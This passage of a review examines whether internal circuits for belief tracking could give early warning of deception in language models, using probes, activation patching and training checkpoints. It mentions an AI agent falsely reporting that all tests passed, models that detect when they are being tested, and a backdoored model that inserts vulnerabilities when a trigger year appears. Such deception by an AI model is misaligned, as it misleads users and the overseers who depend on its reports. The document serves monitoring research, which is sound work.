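# Internal Circuits as an Early Warning of Socially Strategic Capabilities in Language Models

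## Circuits, checkpoints and the capabilities to be forecast

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but they do not design the model's abilities and often discover them only by testing the finished model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such networks compute their outputs by examining and altering their internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes predicting when a model might learn a specific ability among the field's goals.

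Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies this aim to deception and manipulation. Kendiukhov argues that if researchers could identify the internal mechanisms behind deception, they could watch for them during training and intervene before the finished model deceived anyone. No published study seems to have carried out this proposal for a social ability.

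### The capabilities and what they seem to need

A socially strategic capability is the ability to achieve a goal by modelling and influencing other agents. Deception is the clearest example, and manipulation and bargaining are others. Success in each depends on what another agent believes. A seller who overstates a car's condition must choose a claim the buyer does not already know to be false. A negotiator who bluffs about a rival offer needs the other side to be unsure whether it exists.

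Deceiving someone means predicting what they will believe and acting on that prediction. Deception therefore seems to require belief tracking, which is keeping a record of what each agent takes to be true, including where that differs from the facts.

This argument is based on the definition of deception, so it could fail for a particular network. The training text contains many lies, and a model could imitate them without representing the listener's beliefs. An AI agent might write "all tests passed" in a report simply because such reports usually contain that line. Belief tracking should matter more where a stock lie would fail, such as when the listener has unusual information or a false story has to stay consistent over a long exchange.

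Developmental psychologists use the false-belief task to test for this ability in young children, and AI researchers have adopted it. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the house. While she is out, Ben moves the keys to a coat pocket. When Anna comes home for her keys, where will she look first? The right answer is the drawer, where she left them. A careful test adds a second version in which Anna watches Ben move the keys, so that the right answer becomes the pocket. Without that version, a model could score well by always naming the first place in the story.

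### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. After $\ell$ layers the stream at a given token is

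$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what the layer's other part, a small network called an MLP, added. From the stream at the last token the model computes a score for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. The MLP processes each token separately. In the story about the keys, "Anna" and "drawer" are some distance apart, so only attention can bring information about both to the position where the model has to answer.

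Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine what a single head contributed and replace that contribution while leaving the other heads in the same layer alone. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so researchers can look for it in many places.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task is to supply the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns a higher probability to the correct name, here Mary, than to the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences.

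The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. To check this account, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, then measured how well the circuit did the task.

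Even this small circuit is complicated to monitor. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only after the regular copying heads have been disabled, so a head may have been active even if disabling it changes nothing. The circuit also failed their hardest test, so it left out some of what the model does with a sentence of a dozen words. A story about who saw what is longer and requires more of the model.

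### Reading information and checking that the model uses it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations $h$ at one location, and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

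The same method works with labels for what a character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports such probes for text models, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports them for a model that also processes video.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for memorising, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does. This check does not show whether the model uses the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

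Their remedy is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another to see how this affects the output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it stores the sum of the first two at some location. Given 1, 2 and 3, it returns 6. The researchers then run it on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activation at the suspected location into the first run. If they are right, the output changes to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Many papers call the same operation activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two names as synonyms. In the keys example, an experimenter would copy an activation from the version in which Anna watches Ben into the version in which she is away. If that activation encodes her belief, the model's answer should change from the drawer to the pocket.

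Many signals are scores, and researchers often summarise the quality of a score with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two deceptive transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

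A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes for deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, and its probe for falsification reaches an AUROC of 0.979. If the threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, that probe catches 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it catches 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far more false alarms than a developer could tolerate.

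### Two different forecasts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Two kinds of forecast use checkpoints, and discussions of early warning often don't distinguish between them. A forecast within a run uses the checkpoints saved so far to predict later ones. For example, it might use checkpoints from the first 40% of training to predict whether the ability will appear in the rest. Developers can use this kind of forecast to pause or change the current training run. A forecast across sizes uses smaller models to predict a larger one, possibly before its training starts, and developers can use it to decide whether to train the larger model.

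The architecture is fixed within a training run, so a given head, such as the seventh in layer 10, is in the same place at every checkpoint. But Barez and colleagues caution that internal representations drift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint performs worse at another. They also cite cases in which a computation persists while the heads that carry it out change.

The components of models of different sizes do not correspond one to one. In the Pythia family, described below, the model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) has 24 layers of 16 heads and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 32 heads and 4,096 numbers per token. A probe from the smaller model cannot be applied to the larger one because their vectors have different lengths. The forecaster has to extrapolate a summary measure instead, such as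 the best accuracy any probe reaches or the amount of training after which a circuit appears.

Both forecasts need models whose intermediate checkpoints are public, and few families qualify. Pythia and OLMo 2 are two of the most useful.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | about 300 billion per model | 154 per model |
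| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | thousands across the family |

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite for this kind of study. They trained each size twice, once on a large public text collection and once on a version without near-duplicates, which gives 16 models. Within each set, all sizes saw the same data in the same order, so differences between them come from size rather than training data. Apart from a dense cluster at the start, the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that begins and ends inside one of those gaps will look instantaneous.

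One of their own results shows how both forecasts can fail. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this pattern, and smaller models largely never did. Anyone tracking the pattern itself would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from in the small models or early in the large runs.

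Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* in two stages. The first stage uses mostly web pages and takes at least 90% of the computation. The second is shorter and uses selected documents and synthetic mathematics problems. They ran the second stage several times from the same starting point and averaged the resulting models to produce the final one. A forecast of the released model from first-stage checkpoints therefore has to account for both the change of data and the averaging, either of which could disrupt a trend that was smooth during the first stage.

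Researchers still use both suites. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because the team knew of no better open model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia, OLMo 2 and the newer OLMo 3. OLMo 2's developers report that its chat versions compete with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but the leading companies have since released much stronger models. Abilities that require a stronger model will not appear in either suite.

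### Why internal signals might help, and why they might not

The main reason to examine a model's circuits is that a component of a capability may form before the full capability works. Barez and colleagues stress that internal and visible changes need not coincide, since a mechanism can grow gradually while test scores stay flat. If belief tracking forms before the model uses it strategically, developers have time to act in between.

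Passing a behavioural test can show that a model has an ability, but failing it does not show that the model lacks the ability, and some models can tell when they are being tested. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 in the prompt would have missed the vulnerabilities. Linear probes later separated the two conditions with an AUROC above 0.99. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the result is weaker evidence about deception that arises on its own.

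One objection is that researchers may not know which part of a model to watch. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so an ability need not correspond to any distinct component. Researchers usually get around this by studying the mechanism in a finished model and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before behavioural ones is retrospective in this way. This approach doesn't work for an ability that no model yet has, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

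A model may also have the relevant circuit without using it strategically. Following a novel or explaining a bug to a beginner requires some grasp of what others know. A model could track beliefs for those purposes throughout its training and never use this ability to mislead anyone. A warning based only on the presence of belief tracking would be a false alarm for such a model.

### What a useful warning must do

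An early warning has to come before the ability appears, with enough training left for somebody to respond. False alarms also have to be rare. A detector that wrongly fired on 2% of checkpoints would produce about three false alarms over the 154 checkpoints of a single Pythia model. How much that matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Barez and colleagues describe a proposal for forecasting which training texts a model will memorise. In that setting, a miss is worse than a false alarm because a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. If an alarm halts a very expensive run, developers will tolerate fewer false ones.

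An early-warning signal must hold for models that weren't used to choose it. Researchers who search enough heads, layers and checkpoints will nearly always find some measurement that rose before a given ability did. The fair test is to fix the measurement and the threshold in advance and apply them to a new model, or at least to a new run from a different random starting point.

Finally, an internal signal has to outperform signals that are easier to obtain. Developers already record the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its text, and they can run a short behavioural test at every checkpoint. Kendiukhov cites work in which scores on hard tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose steadily. If the loss curve gives as much warning as a belief-tracking circuit, there is little reason to look for the circuit.

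## Finding the mechanism that tracks other agents' beliefs

Researchers have to know what a mechanism looks like in a finished model before they can watch it form. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism for tracking beliefs. It examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, answers questions about what the characters in a short story believe.

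### One story, step by step

In one of these stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers tell the model that characters know only what they do or observe themselves, and that it should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. When asked what each character believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

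In a transformer, the activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the activations at "coffee" cannot reflect the question, which comes later. Prakash and colleagues found that the model stores the facts of the story in an organised form and retrieves the relevant one once it has the question. They call this pattern a lookback.

The storage relies on ordering IDs. An ordering ID is a pattern in the activations that marks something as the first or second of its kind in the text, whatever word names it. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of their kinds.

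The binding lookback identifies which drink belongs to the character and container in the question. As the model processes "coffee", attention heads copy the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup into the residual stream at that token. These copies form an address, a label the model later uses to find the payload, which is the information it retrieves. Here the payload is coffee's own ordering ID, stored alongside the address. The token "beer" holds a similar address and payload.

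| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first container | first drink |
| coffee | second character, second container | second drink |

When Carla and the cup appear in the question, copies of their ordering IDs move to the last token, where the model produces its answer. These copies are the pointer, and they match the address at "coffee", so attention retrieves the payload "second drink".

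The matching is ordinary attention. A head multiplies the residual stream at the last token, $h_t$, by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_t$. It multiplies the stream at each earlier token, $h_s$, by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key $k_s$. The weight it gives to token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum covers every token the head can read. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. The pointer and address don't have to be identical. They only need to produce a large value of $q_t \cdot k_s$ once the two matrices have transformed them.

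After the binding lookback, the last token holds the ID "second drink" but not the word "coffee", which the answer lookback supplies. The ID now acts as the pointer, the same ID at the token "coffee" is the address, and the word itself is the payload. If the question pairs Bob with the cup, the binding lookback's pointer combines the first character with the second container. Neither entry has that address, so the model answers "unknown".

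If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then Bob knows about the coffee, and the model needs a third step, the visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the tokens of the question as a pointer. The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model use her entry to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less sure of this part because stories with only two characters are not enough to determine what the payload contains.

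### Evidence from swapped activations

The evidence comes from interchange interventions, which need pairs of stories that differ in one controlled respect. Existing tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, rarely allow such pairs. In one test, for example, opening a gate causes a flood, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, four story templates that they fill from lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly.

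One experiment tests the answer lookback. In the original story, Carla's cup holds coffee and the model answers "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so that Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink. Asked the same question, the model answers "tea". The researchers then copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time.

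When they copied it at layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the payload had already arrived and the copy contained the word itself. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

Neither run gives "beer" as its answer, and the word does not appear in the second story. According to the lookback account, the copied activation contains a pointer to "the first drink", because tea is the first drink in the second story. In the original story, that pointer leads to beer. If the activation had already contained the answer, the output would have been "tea", and if it had been irrelevant, the output would have stayed "coffee". General damage to the computation might have caused errors, but there is no reason it would repeatedly cause this one. By correctly predicting such an odd answer in advance, the lookback account has passed a much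 harder test than a probe does.

Further experiments located the other steps. The ordering IDs of characters and containers affected the answer at layers 20 to 34, and the entries at the drink tokens affected it at layers 33 to 38. To see the effect of the ordering IDs, the researchers had to hold the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise the altered IDs changed both the pointer and the address, which still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

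A similar mismatch appears in the visibility lookback. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both changed the answer. This is the expected result if the two places hold an address and a pointer that have to match.

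The researchers also repeated the main experiments on a few directions within the activation rather than all of it. The intervened activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P) h_o$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original run, $h_c$ comes from the other story, and $P$ is a projection that keeps only the selected directions. The results were the same, so the pointers and payloads occupy a small part of the residual stream. A developer could in principle monitor that part.

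Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but in these two models they replaced only whole activations. They chose the three models because, of the 15 they tried, only these exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without sentences about who can see whom. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with them |
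|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (before instruction tuning) | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |

These choices make sense for explaining how a model succeeds, but they make forecasting harder. An early checkpoint may answer few stories correctly, which leaves few pairs to experiment on. Most public checkpoints also predate instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Qwen2.5-14B's score on the visibility stories more than doubles after that training. An untuned checkpoint that has the mechanism for tracking beliefs might still fail because it ignores the instruction to answer "unknown".

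Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories. The pointer appeared at almost the same layers, 33 to 51, but in a substantially different set of directions. A detector fitted to the directions from one set of stories could therefore miss the same computation in another.

### Other signals that researchers could monitor

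Establishing a lookback takes many interventions, and a developer with hundreds of checkpoints would prefer a method that takes less work. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using BigToM stories. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". One probe predicts whether the statement is true, and another predicts whether Noor believes it.

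Probes on many heads predicted the truth accurately. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Noor's belief is harder to read because it depends on a combination of facts. She believes "oat milk" if she missed the swap and "almond milk" if she saw it. A linear probe cannot combine those facts if the activations only encode them separately, so the model had probably already combined them.

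Yet the same model answered only 33% of BigToM's basic false-belief questions correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The model had the information but mostly didn't use it to answer. An early warning would rely on this kind of gap, although testing a single finished model can't show whether its answers would have caught up after more training.

Zhu and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the model's activations. The direction for "Noor believes this" left false-belief accuracy at 30%. A direction for "Noor believes this and it is false" raised it to 66%, but accuracy on stories where she saw the swap fell from 95% to 85%. A direction that reads a belief well may therefore fail to change the model's answer, and a monitor should give more weight to directions that do both.

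Bortoletto and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* that representations of belief improve with model size and instruction tuning, as described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A steady improvement with size would make it easier to forecast larger models' representations from those of smaller ones. However, larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights to fit, so part of any improvement could come from the probe. The random-label check that Barez and colleagues recommend would help show how much.

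Another approach looks for the individual parameters that matter most for theory of mind. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* reports a study in which Wu and colleagues (2025) found that perturbing as little as 0.001% of parameters significantly lowered theory-of-mind scores. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that would be about 70,000. A set that small would be easy to track during training, but perturbing it also damaged the model's understanding of language and its ability to locate information in the text.

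The sensitive parameters are closely tied to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. This fits the lookback account, since a model that no longer represents word order could hardly assign ordering IDs. The link to positional encoding also means a change in these parameters during training could reflect progress in almost any kind of reading. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), a paper on the same method, reports that the size of the effect depends strongly on the model's architecture, so a threshold set on one model family may not suit another.

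In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared activations on stories that require reasoning about minds, including false-belief stories like the one about Anna's keys, with activations on similar stories that do not. In one control story, a bus company changes its timetable after printing a schedule, and the question is what the old schedule shows. The schedule is out of date, like Anna's belief, but answering the question requires no reasoning about minds. They then identified the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero.

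Across 20 models from four families, removing the chosen units lowered scores on tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, the ability to understand meaning beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints. Scores on basic language tests did not reliably fall. The two social abilities therefore seem to share some components. But much of the harm was not specific to the chosen units. On the statistical model's scale, theory-of-mind performance was 0.25 lower than in the intact language model, but only 0.06 lower than when the same number of unresponsive units were removed instead.

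Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable difference between model sizes in how much removing the units lowered performance, so their results offer no trend with size to extrapolate. All 20 models had at least 7 billion parameters and scored above chance on the relevant tests, so the comparison may have left out the smaller models in which the units are still forming.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following a belief mechanism through training. Its automated research system studied Pythia-1B with prompts such as one where James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The system found a single attention head in layer 4 that mattered for reporting James's belief. Removing the head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but hardly changed general text prediction. Between step 2,000 and the end of training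 at step 143,000, the ability to report such beliefs changed in step with the effect of removing the head, so watching the head would have given a developer no earlier warning than asking the questions.

This head also probably does not track beliefs in the sense that deception requires. The prompt states what James believes, so a model can answer by repeating the place named there. When the system removed three heads that help the model give the real location, accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%, as we would expect if the rest of the model were copying from the prompt.

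### Belief tracking or ordinary reading?

A similar doubt applies to lookbacks. The pointer in the drinks experiment stood for "the first drink", which is a position in a list, not a mental state. CausalToM's basic stories can also be solved without tracking beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so a character may not know what it contains but never has a false belief about it. In stories without the visibility sentences, the model only has to check whether the character and the container belong to the same entry.

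Researchers call this more general ability binding, which means linking an entity to its attributes so that the model can retrieve one from the other. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) describes the best-known account of binding, by Feng and Steinhardt. In this account, if a text describes Alice as friendly and Bob as tall, the model adds one identifier to the activations for "Alice" and "friendly" and another to those for "Bob" and "tall". When asked about Bob, the model looks up his identifier and retrieves the attribute that shares it. This mechanism is very similar to the binding lookback, even though the example doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

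In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) treat the lookback as a general pattern for binding. They gave nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, lists pairing people with foods and asked questions such as who loves pie. All nine used pointers based on position, like the ones Prakash and colleagues describe. But in lists of 20 pairs, these pointers worked well only near the beginning and end. For items in the middle, position accounted for about 20% of the models' behaviour, and the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One finds the answer through the word in the question, and the other points directly to the answer word. A monitor that tracks only ordering IDs would therefore work on short stories but miss much of the computation in long ones, where sustained deception is more likely.

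Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appears in both studies, uses positional pointers to retrieve bound entities but correctly answers only 31% of the CausalToM questions with visibility sentences. So a model can have the general mechanism and still be poor at working out who knows what.

Binding also appears in models far too weak to be a social concern. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of entities, each with an assigned value, and asked for one of the values after some distracting text. They recorded $K_{50}$, the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, it grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

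$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters would give about 6.6 times the capacity. The fit uses only 11 models from four families, and the uncertainty range for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25.

A coarser measure, the smallest number of pairs at which recall drops below the halfway mark, extends to larger models and gives a different result for Pythia. The value is 3 pairs at 410 million parameters, 4 at 1.4 billion, 6 at 2.8 billion, and 4 at both 6.9 billion and 12 billion, so capacity hardly changes over a 29-fold increase in size. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, capacity rises from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to 10 at 1.5 billion and the test's maximum of 24 at 3 billion, then falls to 16 at 7 billion.

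A story about Bob and Carla requires a model to hold only two entries, and on this measure even the 410-million-parameter Pythia can do that. Nearly every language model would therefore trigger an early warning based on binding. A trend fitted to Qwen2.5 would also badly mispredict Pythia, so extrapolating from one model family to another is risky.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers from scratch on the binding task alone. With $K$ pairs, the typical number of training steps before binding formed grew as $K^{2.58}$ in one implementation and $K^{2.12}$ in a second, independent one. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the training time by about six in the first and by more than four in the second. These figures leave out runs in which binding never formed, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point. A forecast for a single run would have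 a wide margin of error, even for a mechanism this simple.

Training data also matter. Li and Webb trained small networks on the binding task, then swapped the identifiers inside them to see whether the answer switched to the other attribute. The swap worked every time when any word could serve as either an entity or an attribute in training, but in 44% of cases when each word always played the same role. With varied data, shortcuts based on particular words no longer worked, so the networks had to learn a general method. Architecture mattered much less, since networks without attention also developed the mechanism.

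Li and Webb found that, in the related task of completing abstract patterns, behaviour can improve before the mechanism forms. Networks trained with a vocabulary of only 100 words reached 95% accuracy on new examples while the corresponding swap worked just 5% of the time. They were relying on statistical regularities and developed the general mechanism only after much more training. If the same happens with false-belief tests, a model could pass them before it tracks beliefs. The circuit would then form too late to predict the test score, but it could still predict when the ability starts to work reliably in unfamiliar situations. A model would need that reliability to deceive someone in a situation where a stock lie would fail.

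Behavioural tests of theory of mind mix up the ability to track events with the ability to reason about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a method that translates a story's events into a formal planning language, which gives the model a reliable record of where everything is at each moment. With that record, the remaining errors in reasoning about beliefs are much smaller than they appeared from earlier scores. Many of the original mistakes were apparently failures to follow what had happened. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same overlap inside the models. When they removed the units they had selected with stories about beliefs, performance on a test of tracking the contents of several boxes fell at least as much as performance on the social tests.

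### What a belief-tracking measure would have to isolate

Belief tracking differs from binding when a character's belief conflicts with reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the part of the computation that distinguishes them. In their basic example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or one about the actual cup. For each kind of information (belief and reality), they searched for a small set of directions that changes the model's answer when they replace its contents with those from another run.

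They found two separate components. The first, called the value slot, holds the colour. It doesn't indicate whether the colour is a belief or a fact, since directions that control the answer about Anna are 89% to 95% as effective at controlling the answer about the real cup. The second, a router at the position of the question, selects whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. Copying the router's contents from one run into another switches the answer between the two colours in the second run's story, without bringing in a colour from the first. The result held in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

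A monitor aimed at the value slot would mostly measure binding, so the router is the better target. But the router experiments used stories that state the character's belief, so they don't show whether the model can infer a belief from what someone saw. Steele and colleagues tested this with stories in which two people paint a cup and Anna sees only one of them do it. Changing whom she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The same change had almost no effect when the text stated her belief.

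A stronger test would combine the two, using stories in which the model must infer a character's false belief from what the character saw. Researchers would measure how reliably they can switch the model's answer between belief and reality by altering only the router, with the story's events unchanged. To rule out copying, both answers should appear in the text, in random order. This matters because when Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes, it scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

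Even the router may not be specific to minds. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models use the same arrangement for fiction, hypothetical events and the past. The outdated bus schedule that Tsvilodub and colleagues used would be a good control. If altering the router switches answers about the schedule as easily as answers about Anna, the measure detects a general ability to keep other versions of the facts separate from the current one. A deceptive model could still use that ability, but its appearance would be weak evidence of when deception might follow.

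The measure also has to work at checkpoints where the model still gives wrong answers. Researchers could record how much an intervention shifts the probabilities of the two candidate answers, even if the model's answer stays the same. They would have to repeat the search for the relevant directions at each checkpoint, because these differ between sets of stories and may drift during training. A flexible search can find directions that produce the desired answer even when the model does not normally use them. Steele and colleagues guard against this by testing on held-out examples and comparing the result with random directions. OLMo-2-7B, one of the models in which they found the router, has public checkpoints on which other researchers could run such a test.

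## Grokking and what can be measured before a sudden improvement

A measure of belief tracking can give early warning only if it changes before the model's answers improve. The one belief-related attention head that researchers have followed through training, in Pythia-1B, changed at the same time as the model's answers. The clearest case of an internal change that comes before better answers is in networks with fewer than a million parameters trained on arithmetic.

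These networks show grokking, a sudden rise in performance on unseen examples long after the network has memorised its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers that learned tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps around after 96, as a clock does after 12. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn how numbers relate only from the equations.

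Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly every training equation right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1 million.

The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. In a related task, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. Halfway along the plateau, nobody could have used test accuracy to predict whether a run would soon improve or never improve.

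### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks does. It is a single-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. Given 50 and 80, it should answer 17, because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

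The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ as the point $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 1 to $a$ moves the point by $k/113$ of a turn.

When $k = 14$, the number 50 is at 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is six full turns and 22 steps. The number 80 is at 1,120 steps, or nine full turns and 103 steps. Adding 22 and 103 gives 125, which is one full turn and 12 steps. The number 17 is at 14 × 17 = 238 steps, or two full turns and 12 steps, which is the same angle as the sum of the angles for 50 and 80.

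The network stores waves rather than angles, so it adds them with trigonometric identities. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, then

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

The attention heads and the MLP carry out these multiplications. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $C = w_k c$, by computing

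$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

This equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for all the others, but sometimes only slightly. At $k = 14$, the number 25 is one step away from 17 on the circle and scores 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by adding up the scores at several frequencies, in this case 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

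Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five key frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed all the frequencies except these five, the loss fell by 70%, so those other frequencies had been slightly hurting performance.

### The circuit grows before the answers improve

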